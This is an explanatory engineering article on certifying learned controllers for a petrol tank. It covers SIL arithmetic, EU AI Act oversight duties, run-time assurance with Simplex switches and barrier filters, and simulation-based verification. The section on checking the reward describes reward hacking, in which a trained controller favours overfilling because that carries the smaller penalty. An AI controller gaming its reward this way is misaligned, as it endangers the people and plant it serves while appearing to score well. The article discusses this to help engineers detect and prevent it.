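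A third edition of IEC 61508 is being prepared to replace the 2010 edition. IEC closed voting on Part 1 on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition will address AI by class. Under the draft scope given in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It provides no route for class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. The matching clause for Part 3, which covers software, mentions all three classes, but the wording BSI gives is too unclear to establish what a class III developer would have to do.

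Getting a SIL for a class II controller will therefore require two documents that were still drafts in May 2026. Keeping the controller outside the safety function avoids the wait for them to be finished.

### The calculation for the tank

Suppose the depot has evidence that its flow controller really does manage one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If it runs all year, that makes

0.00001 × 8,760 = 0.088 demands a year

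on the shutdown, or roughly one every 11 years. The depot then needs a tolerable rate of overfilling. IEC 61508 leaves the choice of SIL for each application to people who know it, so the depot has to propose a rate and defend it to the safety regulator. Suppose they settle on one overfill in 10,000 years. That sounds remote, but a company with 500 such tanks would expect one every 20 years.

Dividing the tolerable rate by the demand rate gives the share of demands on which the shutdown may fail:

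0.0001 / 0.088 = 0.00114, or about 1 in 880

A target of 1 failure in 880 is near the strict end of the SIL 2 band. A shutdown that fails 1 time in 200 is also SIL 2, but with it the tank would overflow about once in 2,300 years. The permit should therefore state the 1 in 880 target as well as the SIL.

If the tolerable rate is ten times stricter, the shutdown can fail on at most 1 demand in 8,800, which is SIL 3. The depot could meet this target by duplicating sensors and valves, or by testing them more often. It could also add another layer of protection, such as an independent alarm that prompts an operator to stop the flow. If the operator does so nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the demands reach the shutdown, and a failure rate of 1 in 880 is enough again.

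| Case | Demands on the shutdown per year | Tolerable overfills | Shutdown may fail on | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller at the limit | 0.088 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 880 | SIL 2 |
| Ten times stricter | 0.088 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 8,800 | SIL 3 |
| Stricter, with an operator who stops nine in ten | 0.0088 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 880 | SIL 2 |
| Controller that causes one demand a year | 1 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | Border of SIL 3 and 4 |

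If a person who stops nine errors in ten is removed, the shutdown must fail a tenth as often to meet the same safety target, so an operator who plans to run a depot unattended should buy the better shutdown at the start.

The last row of the table may be the most realistic for a new learned controller, since nobody can yet show how often it fails. One option is to assume a high failure rate at first, have an operator watch every fill, and lower the assumed rate as the operating record grows. Statistical evidence for a rate of 0.00001 failures an hour would require a very large number of operating hours.

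Plant records should also override the general figure when they show a higher demand rate. The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times in a little over three months, or about 50 times a year. If each of those failures had threatened an overfill, the demand rate would have been more than 500 times the one assumed here.

The calculation also depends on the controller and the shutdown failing independently. Suppose 1 demand in 100 comes from a fault that disables the shutdown too, such as the failure of a gauge they share. The tank then overflows about once in 1,100 years, even if the shutdown is otherwise perfect. If several tanks use the same trained program, one bad retraining could also raise the demand rate on all of them in the same week. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise a similar concern about AI systems shared by several reactor sites.

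If the depot had also put the learned controller in charge of the emergency stop, no separate shutdown system would catch the controller's failures, and the controller would have to meet the safety target alone. It could have only one dangerous failure in about 88 million hours, which is SIL 3 for continuous operation, or one in 880 million hours for the stricter target, which is SIL 4. Few people, if any, could demonstrate such a low failure rate for a neural network.

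### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, counts six such uses in critical infrastructure: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In each of them, the Act covers only AI intended as a safety component. The list doesn't include petrol storage or rail, so it doesn't cover the example tank. The tank's controller could still come under the Act as a safety component of a product that other EU law requires an outside body to assess.

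The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation doesn't qualify, but the next paragraph of the law brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

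The provider of a learned controller that doses chlorine at a waterworks, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, may describe its purpose as saving chemicals. The controller still seems to meet the amended definition if an overdose could make people ill. But the definition doesn't specify whether to judge the controller's failure with the waterworks' other protections working or without them. If a separate monitor would shut off the dosing in time, the provider can argue that a failure endangers nobody.

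Other texts support the narrower reading. A recital in the 2024 Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. A waterworks needs its dosing controller to function, so the controller doesn't fit that description. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, draft European Commission guidelines also require the system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and they exclude functions that only inform or optimise. But neither a recital nor a guideline can override the articles, so a cautious provider would treat the dosing controller as high-risk.

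Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and the oversight must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

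These duties don't clearly rule out unattended operation. A duty engineer could have the means to check and stop the dosing controller even if the safety argument doesn't depend on it. But a controller that nobody could stop would breach Article 14, and a company that assigned nobody to oversee its controller would breach Article 26.

For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the Article 43 conformity assessment itself by checking its own quality system and technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council's amendment confirms that, among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside body.

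The amendment also moved the start date for these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption article doesn't mention retraining, so a waterworks that installs a learned controller in 2027 and retrains it every winter will want a legal opinion on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

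### Who should do the assessment

The best argument for outside assessment is that the provider otherwise makes too many of the decisions. It states the system's intended purpose, which largely determines whether the strict rules apply, and then judges whether its own product meets them, even though it loses money if the answer is no. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 already calls for more independence as the SIL rises, up to an assessor from a separate organisation at SIL 4, and IEC lists new independence requirements among the changes in the third edition.

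Defenders of self-assessment can reply that there are hardly any outside assessors and little to assess against. The European Parliament and Council say that late standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than they expected, and they gave the same reasons for the delay to 2027. The amendment's list of codes for appointing outside bodies covers regulated products and biometrics, but not critical infrastructure. An assessor who examines only the product also can't know what it will be connected to. The tank calculation depends on this depot's gauges, valves and operators, and a certificate issued at the controller's factory would cover none of them.

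That reply is a good argument against requiring outside assessment of every system in 2027. It is much weaker for a controller that will run unattended next to a serious hazard, because no operator will be there to catch what the provider missed. The depot can get most of the benefit of outside assessment without a change in the law by hiring an independent functional safety assessor to examine the whole installation, including the evidence for the controller's demand rate.

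### Matching the evidence to the risk

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how autonomous the system is. When a failure would matter little, they see room for flexibility if a human makes the decisions, but if the AI operates by itself, the operator has to maintain it and control changes so that its performance doesn't decline. When a failure could seriously affect safety and people can verify the output before acting on it, the verification has to be robust. If there is no time to verify it, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage.

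The regulators offer the grid as one way to think about risk and make no claim about how to quantify it. Their paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance. The grid puts supervised and unattended operation in the same half, but a certifier can separate them by using the tank's four autonomy levels as columns. Each cell in the table below adds to the cells above it and to its left.

| Harm if nothing else stops the error | Advisory | Supervised closed loop | On-call closed loop | Unattended |
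|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: late deliveries, wasted electricity | Tests on recorded data | Count of how often the controller triggers safety equipment | Monitoring for declining performance; control of changes | Tested automatic fallback |
| Serious: an injury, or a spill that the bund contains | Trial showing that operators reject bad advice | Calculated target for the safety layer; proof of its independence | Timed takeover drills | Target met without counting on an operator |
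| Severe: deaths, or loss of supply to a city | Separate check of each recommendation before anyone acts | Pessimistic demand rate until records support a better one | Review by an assessor outside the project | Separate organisation accepts the whole safety case before the start |

The rows measure harm with no other protection in place. If a depot operator assumed a working shutdown, it would put its tank in the top row and never have to show that the shutdown works. After Buncefield, a large petrol tank clearly belongs in the bottom row.

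The table leaves out any harm that the controller prevents. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed chamber for handling radioactive material. The risk that the AI damages the chamber may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares the workers. A safety case for the tank could likewise count any overfills that the controller prevents by reacting sooner than a tired operator, as long as the depot has measured them.

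Many cells have no standard written for AI yet. For an AI system in a reactor control room, the three regulators advise finding the closest existing standards, listing where the AI doesn't fit them, and covering each gap with another measure. That measure could be an AI-based technique that gives some confidence in how the system might fail, or conventional equipment to which the standards fully apply. In October 2024 the NRC reported on a similar review of its own regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI, though clarification might help in some areas. For the tank, the largest gap is the missing failure rate for the controller. The simplest way to cover it is a shutdown system good enough to keep the tank safe even if that rate is high.

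## Bounding the controller with limits and an independent safety layer

A shutdown that keeps the tank safe even when its controller performs badly is a form of run-time assurance, in which separate equipment or software checks a controller's commands while the plant runs and overrides the dangerous ones. Fighter aircraft already use it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

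Auto GCAS did not depend on the pilot acting correctly. A certifier can treat a neural network the same way, assuming that any of its commands may be wrong and asking whether the equipment around it still keeps the plant safe. To answer that, the depot must state exactly where the controller may act and choose a mechanism that keeps it there.

### An operating envelope that equipment can check

An envelope written for people can include phrases such as "normal conditions". At run time, a program has to work out from signals, many times a minute, whether each condition holds. For the tank, the depot might write these checks:

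| Check | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Both gauges read between 2.00 and 14.00 m | PID loop takes over |
| Flow | Flow meter reads no more than 0.25 cubic metres a second | Inlet closes |
| Rate of change | Neither gauge reading rises by more than 0.13 m in a minute | Inlet closes |
| Agreement between gauges | Readings differ by no more than 0.10 m | Inlet closes |
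| Agreement with flow | Gauges and flow meter imply levels within 0.30 m of each other | Inlet closes |
| Equipment status | Valve position matches its command; shutdown in service and tested on time | Inlet closes |
| Data quality | Every reading is less than 10 seconds old | Inlet closes |
| Product and route | Petrol, with valves lined up to this tank | Delivery does not start |

Several of these numbers follow from the equipment. If each gauge can read up to 0.05 m too high or too low, two healthy gauges can differ by up to 0.10 m. In one minute at full flow, the level can rise by 0.03 m and a gauge's error can change by up to 0.10 m. A reading that rises by more than 0.13 m in a minute therefore points to a fault.

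The age check catches stale data, such as a last good value that stays on the screen after the link to the gauge drops. It would not catch a stuck gauge that keeps sending fresh copies of the same number, so the depot also needs the comparison with the flow meter. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reported that petrol was entering Tank 912 at 550 cubic metres an hour while the gauge reading stayed the same. In the example tank, that flow raises the level by 1.1 m an hour, so the comparison would trigger an alarm after about 16 minutes.

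The response at a limit depends on which measurements are still reliable. If the level passes 14.00 m and both gauges work, the PID loop can use their readings to control it. If the gauges disagree, the PID loop has no better data than the learned controller, so the inlet has to close. Auto GCAS has the opposite rule because recovering an aircraft, unlike closing a valve, requires measurements. It must not start a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, since a manoeuvre based on false navigation data could fly the aircraft into the ground.

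### Fixed limits on the output

The simplest mechanism is a clamp, which cuts any command outside a fixed range back to the nearest permitted value:

applied flow = max(0, min(0.25, requested flow))

The limits reduce a request for 0.40 cubic metres a second to 0.25 and raise a negative request to zero. A few lines of code or a mechanical stop on the valve can enforce them, and an inspector can test them in an afternoon.

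However, a clamp does not adjust to the tank's level, so any fixed cap above zero still allows an overfill. If the depot halves the cap to 0.125 cubic metres a second, a tank at 14.00 m overflows after 67 minutes instead of 33.

The depot can also limit how fast the flow changes, to avoid pressure surges in the pipe. If that limit applied to closing the valve as well as opening it, the tank could overflow before the valve had closed. At 0.01 cubic metres a second per minute, the valve would take 25 minutes to close from full flow, and the level would rise by another 37.5 cm. The emergency shutdown therefore has to bypass the limit.

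All of this assumes that the depot can enforce the flow it chooses. The COMAH Competent Authority found that control room staff at Buncefield had little control over the flow rates and timing of two of the three pipelines. A learned controller in the same position could issue correct commands and still have little effect on the tank.

### The Simplex arrangement

Unlike a clamp, the Simplex architecture takes the state of the plant into account. Engineers developed it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller runs the plant and needs no guarantees. A simpler, trusted controller stands by. A decision module monitors the plant and the proposed commands, and switches to the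 trusted controller when it detects an unsafe action.

The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) warn against blocking only the actions that lead directly to an unsafe state, because the action that made the crash unavoidable may have come many steps earlier. The designer therefore has to find the safe set, which is the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the plant within its limits.

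For the tank, the most basic trusted action is to close the inlet. Suppose the equipment needs at most 4 minutes to detect a high level and close the valve. At full flow, the level rises by 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 m in that time. If the gauge may also read 0.05 m too low, the cut-off must be at

15.00 − 0.12 − 0.05 = 14.83 m

The figure is slightly pessimistic, since the flow falls as the valve closes.

The decision module can then work in steps of, say, one minute. It reads the level, predicts where the requested flow would take it, and passes the request on only if the predicted level is inside the safe set. At 14.82 m, a request for 0.25 cubic metres a second would take the level to 14.85 m, which is outside the safe set, so the inlet closes instead. A request for 0.05 cubic metres a second would take the level only to 14.826 m, so the request goes through.

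A depot shouldn't rely on a single switch at the last moment, so it can hand control to the PID loop at 14.00 m, the edge of the envelope. At full flow, that leaves nearly 28 minutes before the level reaches 14.83 m, where a separate gauge and valve close the inlet regardless of what either controller commands. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* reports that the official investigators called for independent and automatic overfill prevention, so that safety doesn't depend on someone answering an alarm. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) uses fully automatic protection to SIL 1 as the benchmark for petrol tanks with walls over 5 m that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. The example tank fits that description, but its target of 1 failure in 880 demands is stricter than SIL 1.

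In more complicated plants, engineers may not be able to compute the whole safe set in advance. The decision module can instead simulate the trusted controller from the predicted next state, and accept the learned controller's command only if the simulated recovery stays within limits and ends in a state known to be safe. Auto GCAS works roughly this way, and its only recovery manoeuvre on the F-16 is a roll and a pull-up. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulated recoveries are more sensitive to noise.

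### The barrier filter

A Simplex switch discards the learned controller's whole command, even when a small correction would be enough. A barrier filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the plant inside the safe set. The designer first chooses a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the tank, x is the level L, and h = 15.00 − L is the height left before an overfill.

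*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the barrier condition in a form that suits the tank:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here, u is the action, which is the inflow in this example. The term f(x) is how fast the state changes without any action, and B(x) is how strongly the action changes it, so f(x) + B(x)u is the plant's total rate of change. Multiplying this by ∇h(x), the gradient of h, gives the rate at which the margin h grows or shrinks. The designer chooses the gain α, a positive number. Under the condition, the margin may shrink no faster than α times its present size. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the margin may not shrink at all, so a plant that starts inside the set and meets the condition stays there.

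At each moment, the filter picks the permitted u closest to the one the learned controller requested. With nobody drawing petrol off, f is zero. Each cubic metre raises the level by 1/500 of a metre, and a rising level reduces h, so the gradient is −1. With a gain of 0.1 per minute and the level at 14.80 m, the condition is

−60u / 500 ≥ −0.1 × 0.20

which gives u ≤ 0.167. The filter therefore cuts a requested inflow of 0.25 cubic metres a second to about 0.167, and passes a request for 0.10 unchanged. It starts to cut full flow at 14.70 m, permits 0.083 at 14.90 m, and permits nothing at 15.00 m. If the gauge may read 5 cm low, the designer should replace 15.00 with 14.95 in h, and the limit at 14.80 m drops to 0.125.

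A higher gain delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With a gain of 0.2 per minute, the filter would allow full flow until 14.85 m.

The filter's limit also has to be compatible with the other protections. If the limit is 15.00 m and the learned controller keeps requesting full flow, the level rises from 14.70 to 14.83 m in under 6 minutes and trips the independent cut-off. The depot can avoid this by setting the limit at the envelope's edge, h = 14.00 − L. The filter then starts to act at 13.70 m, and the cut-off is needed only if the filter fails.

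The tank's filter always has a solution, because closing the inlet stops the rise. Hobbs and colleagues say that for most plants, the main difficulty is finding a large safe set in which some available action always satisfies the condition. They recommend a backup controller in case the filter finds no solution.

### What the safety layer can and cannot guarantee

The tank calculations don't use any of the neural network's parameters. A certifier can therefore check the cut-off with a tape measure, a stopwatch and some arithmetic, however large the network is, and doesn't need to repeat the check when someone retrains the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because testing and verification before installation can't anticipate everything a learned controller will meet.

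The depot still needs evidence about the controller because the shutdown can fail too. The shutdown's target of 1 failure in 880 demands was based on the controller rarely needing it. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

A safety layer also does not make the controller useful. A controller that left the inlet shut all week would never trigger any of these protections, and the depot would run out of petrol. Failing to supply water or electricity can itself be dangerous. The protections also slow filling. With the filter's limit at 14.00 m, filling from 13.70 to 13.97 m takes at least 23 minutes, compared with 9 at full flow.

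The guarantee also holds only if the plant behaves like the model. Suppose the filter's model includes an outflow of 0.10 cubic metres a second to road tankers, but loading has stopped for the night. With the tank level at its limit, the filter would still permit an inflow of 0.10 to balance the supposed outflow. The level would keep rising by 1.2 cm a minute, and the filter would start to cut the flow only once the gauge reading passed the limit, and then only gradually. Assuming no outflow is safer, though it slows deliveries. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general version of this precaution, in which the filter must satisfy the barrier condition for every disturbance within a stated range.

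### How a safety layer fails and how to find out from the logs

If the filter shares a gauge with the learned controller and that gauge freezes at 13.00 m, the filter calculates a margin of 1.00 m, permits more than full flow and logs no overrides. The failure shows up only if the log also records the flow meter and a second gauge, which would show petrol coming in while the shared gauge stays at 13.00 m. An assessor shouldn't treat a low number of overrides as a good sign until all three readings agree.

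If control returns to the learned controller as soon as its request is safe again, the valve can open and close repeatedly. Suppose tankers draw off 0.05 cubic metres a second, the learned controller always requests full flow, and the PID loop shuts the inlet whenever the level would rise past 14.00 m in the next one-minute step. The level then falls for four minutes and rises for one, so the valve opens and closes 12 times an hour. This chatter wears out valves and appears in the log as many short overrides close together.

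The usual fix is a latch, which keeps the trusted controller active until a separate release condition is met. If the PID loop keeps the inlet shut until the level falls to 13.50 m, the cycle lengthens to about 104 minutes, so control switches to the PID loop about 14 times a day. Auto GCAS also has a latch, which holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Researchers disagree about whether barrier filters eliminate chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say that the filters' smooth output does, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites the chattering of safety filters as a reason to prefer Simplex. They may disagree partly because the formula is smooth but the computer applies it in steps. A filter can also leave a plant stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety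 Filters* (2026) notes that adding a filter to a stable controller can create unwanted resting points, some of which attract the plant. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) lists endless cycles and unbounded trajectories as other possible side effects. In the log, a stuck plant shows a constant reading and a constant gap between the requested and applied actions.

If someone raises the cut-off to 14.95 m to gain storage, 4 minutes at full flow takes the level 7 cm past the rim and spills up to 35,000 litres. The cut-off can also be too high if it was calculated from too low a flow. At the 550 cubic metres an hour that Process Engineering reported for Buncefield, the calculation gives a cut-off of 14.88 m. At the 900 that the pipeline was delivering shortly before the explosion, a tank with that cut-off would fill exactly to the rim, leaving no margin for gauge error. The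 depot should use the highest flow the pipeline can deliver, and compare the rise after every trip with the predicted 12 cm. If a test closure at a safe level takes 6 minutes instead of 4, the cut-off must be lowered to 14.77 m.

The fallback PID loop is well understood, but it may never have taken over from a learned controller. Suppose its set point is 13.50 m and it runs in the background while the learned controller fills the tank from 2.00 to 14.00 m at full flow. During those 400 minutes, its accumulated error grows to 2,200 metre-minutes, because the level is below the set point almost all the time. When the PID loop takes over at 14.00 m, that accumulated error can hold the valve wide open. The level is now half a metre too high, so the error is negative, but it would take about three days at that level to cancel the accumulated error, and the tank is only 33 minutes from overflowing.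 Engineers call this integral windup and fix it by resetting the accumulated error at the handover. The depot still has to test the reset by handing over to the PID loop on a schedule and at different levels, and if the log shows no handovers for six months, the reset has not been tested in that time.

A learned controller can come to depend on the safety layer, for example by requesting full flow until something stops it. If it makes 100 deliveries a year and each ends with the independent cut-off, a cut-off that fails once in 880 demands allows an overfill about every nine years. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the safety layer is in control and how far it changes the commands. The depot can plot the gap between requested and applied flow for each delivery to the tank. If the gap widens after a retraining, the new version is probably relying on the limits more than the old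 one.

Training affects how much a controller relies on its safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that training behind a filter need not reduce the controller's final performance. The filter handles safety, and the controller learns only to do its task well. This is attractive to a developer, but the controller has no reason to stay away from the limits. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) instead subtracts a penalty from the controller's reward whenever the filter changes an action. It reports no constraint violations during training, faster learning, better final performance and less chattering. A certifier should prefer the penalty, because the tank's risk calculation depends on the controller rarely needing the tank's protection.

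### Adaptive designs and recent results

A fixed safety layer must always allow for the worst conditions, so it may intervene unnecessarily. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce those interventions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* proposes a Simplex design with several trusted controllers. Engineers identify the controllers' safe regions before installation, and the system constructs the region for the current conditions as it runs. For the tank, this could allow a later cut-off at low flow. At a quarter of full flow, the level rises only 3 cm in 4 minutes, so the cut-off could be at 14.92 m. But the cut-off would then depend on the flow meter as well as the gauge, and the certifier would have to consider what happens when the meter reads too low.

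Other designs let the trusted and untrusted parts exchange information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. In Synergistic Simplex, the two parts cooperate in perception instead, the stage that interprets sensor data. Better sensing could prevent false alarms. But if a learned component can influence what the trusted part measures, the certifier can no longer ignore the network, which puts the design's main advantage at risk.

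The same difficulty affects *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robot controllers together with a filter so that the controllers learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. The filter searches for the nearest action it rates as safe and uses a fallback if it finds none, but both the rating and the fallback are learned. This may suit a robot playing a game, the paper's running example. For a petrol tank, someone would have to certify the learned filter, which is a similar problem to certifying the learned controller.

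A more conservative approach leaves the filter idle in normal operation. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a main controller that is safe and stable without ever activating its filter, but the result covers linear systems and a controller designed for the purpose, not an arbitrary neural network. The filter in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) works with an existing controller and is guaranteed to leave its commands unchanged within a nominal region around the desired operating point, which makes it easier to add to a working plant.

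A fallback can also be part of the decision to install a controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "deployment contract" with four entries: the range of conditions the controller must handle, the highest acceptable probability of failure, a statistical confidence setting, and a named fallback controller. After testing, the method approves the controller, rejects it, or abstains and leaves a PID or MPC controller running. In simulations of a paper mill and a standard chemical process, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. It approved or rejected 88.6% of controllers and abstained on the rest.

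Writing the fallback into the contract is a good idea because it makes someone responsible for having one that works. But about 1 approved controller in 23 would be unsafe, which is far too many for the tank, and the contract's default settings accept a controller even if it fails in 5% of the specified conditions. A depot could use such a method to choose which controller to try first, but it would still need the independent cut-off at 14.83 m.

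## Testing and verifying the controller before it touches the plant

Even with an independent cut-off at 14.83 m, the tank meets its safety target only if the controller rarely triggers that cut-off. The depot needs evidence of this before the controller sends its first command to the inlet valve, so the evidence has to come from design documents, simulation and mathematical proof. A certifier would ask for it in roughly the order engineers build the controller: the requirements and training reward, the simulator, the trained policy, and the complete system.

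### A safety case in six stages

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It was designed for components that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, where the controller produces its own training data by acting in a simulator. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, each of which adds an argument and its evidence to the safety case. If a requirement is not met, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

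| Stage | What the team produces | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the controller, taken from those for the whole system | No more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can train and test against | Level stays below 14.00 m in simulated fills, even if one gauge freezes |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal testing and independent verification | Choice of simulator, list of faults, number of fills |
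| 4. Learning | Trained controller, log of design choices, internal test results | Network, reward and results of the developers' test fills |
| 5. Verification | Results from a separate team, whose plan the developers have not seen | Fills that start at 13.80 m, just before a gauge freezes |
| 6. Deployment | Test results for the whole system and a log of errors | Tests with the real control computer and shutdown |

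The worked example is a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle. It must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The developers passed it on after 1,000 test missions, in which it reached its destination 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.94 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in about 7.6% of missions.

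The verification team ran 500 more random missions, with similar results, and then 250 that began close to the obstacle. In those 250, the success rate was 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues count both figures as failures and advise returning to stage 3.

The unsafe-zone result shows why the verification plan should be separate and aimed at difficult situations, since random missions had hidden the problem. The success rates show less, because with 250 missions chance alone can move the result by about 6 percentage points either way. A result of 57.6% is therefore compatible with a true rate of 60%, and 60.2% in 1,000 missions doesn't establish that the true rate is above 60%. The team also compared an average with a limit that applies to each mission, but an average can't show whether every mission met the limit. If four missions in five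 spend 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spends 60, the average is 16.

The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and used a program to calculate the vehicle's chances of success (60.4%) and collision (5.8%). The calculation is exact for the model, but the team estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 runs of the same simulator, so the calculation can't reveal the simulator's errors.

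### Checking the reward

Training optimizes the controller for its reward, which may not match its requirements. When they differ, the controller can score well and still behave badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues suggest that their vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

For the tank, suppose each simulated delivery ends as soon as the tank overflows. An overfill adds 100 penalty points, while running late would have added 600 over the rest of the delivery. Training will then favour overfilling because it carries the smaller penalty. If the developers notice this, they could fix it by making the overfill penalty reflect the full loss of the delivery.

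A certifier should ask for the reward as code as well as a description. In the vehicle example, the printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty for a collision, which would reward crashing. The model-checking formulas also swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. These are probably misprints, because the reported results make sense, but the same errors in a training program would produce a controller that aims for the obstacle.

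### Validating the simulator

The simulator supplies the training data, so Imrie and colleagues judge it by the four properties that AMLAS applies to datasets. Accuracy means the simulator reproduces the plant's behaviour, and completeness means it covers the conditions in which the controller will operate. Relevance means the controller receives the same kind of inputs in simulation as on the plant. Balance means training visits rare but important states often enough. The vehicle example avoids the hardest problem, accuracy, because the vehicle exists only in simulation.

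Jang and colleagues compared their papermaking simulator with production records from the real process, which they had set aside for this purpose. They compared how often each measurement took each value, how it depended on its own recent values, and how the process responded to a sudden change in a control setting.

The dependence on the recent past matters because it determines whether averaging readings reduces the error. Suppose the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 5 cm and tends to stay wrong by the same amount all night. A simulator that adds a fresh random error to every reading could match the spread of errors over a year. But a controller trained in it could learn to average the last 25 readings and fill the tank closer to the limit based on that average, which on the real gauge would still contain any error that stayed the same all night.

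Training also tends to exploit simulator errors that make risky behaviour score well. If the simulated valve closes instantly and the real one takes 4 minutes, the highest-scoring policy in simulation may be full flow until just below 14.00 m. On the real tank, the level would then rise by up to another 12 cm, and the PID loop would have to take over at the end of every delivery. A simulator that predicts the existing PID loop's behaviour well enough can therefore still be too inaccurate to train a replacement. Production records are also limited, because they contain only the states that the old controller visited. If it never filled at full flow above 13.50 m, the depot needs extra tests there.

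A common precaution is to vary the simulator's uncertain numbers during training, for example by drawing the valve's closing time from 2 to 6 minutes. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) report testing this technique on simulated robots. A two-legged walker trained this way withstood changes such as weaker motors, but a one-legged hopper trained the same way failed the equivalent test.

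### Sampling faults and rare conditions

Suppose a gauge freezes in one fill in 1,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary fills then has a 37% chance of containing no frozen gauge at all. The depot can instead simulate 1,000 fills that all have a frozen gauge, and correct for the fault's real frequency afterwards. If the controller would overfill the tank in 20 of them, the rate over all fills is

0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

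The correction is only as accurate as the fault frequency it uses. The gauge at Buncefield stuck about 50 times a year. At a depot with 100 deliveries a year, a gauge that sticks that often could affect half the fills, and the same controller would overfill about once a year if nothing else stopped it.

The tests also have to vary when the fault occurs. If the gauge freezes at 3 m, there are hours to notice the problem from the flow meter, but if it freezes at 13.90 m, the tank overflows after 37 minutes at full flow.

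### The power-network competitions

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions have tested learned controllers on simulated electricity grids. The French grid operator RTE launched the series in 2019 to find out whether reinforcement learning could help operators, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). Wind and solar make power flows harder to predict, and operators often have to rely on experience because simulating their options takes too long.

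Each entry is a program, called an agent, that controls the grid in five-minute steps. It must keep the current in every line within the line's thermal limit. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. The agent can change the output of power stations, which is expensive. It can also switch lines or rearrange the connections inside a substation, which costs very little, but there are a huge number of possible changes to choose from. The run ends as soon as any demand goes unmet.

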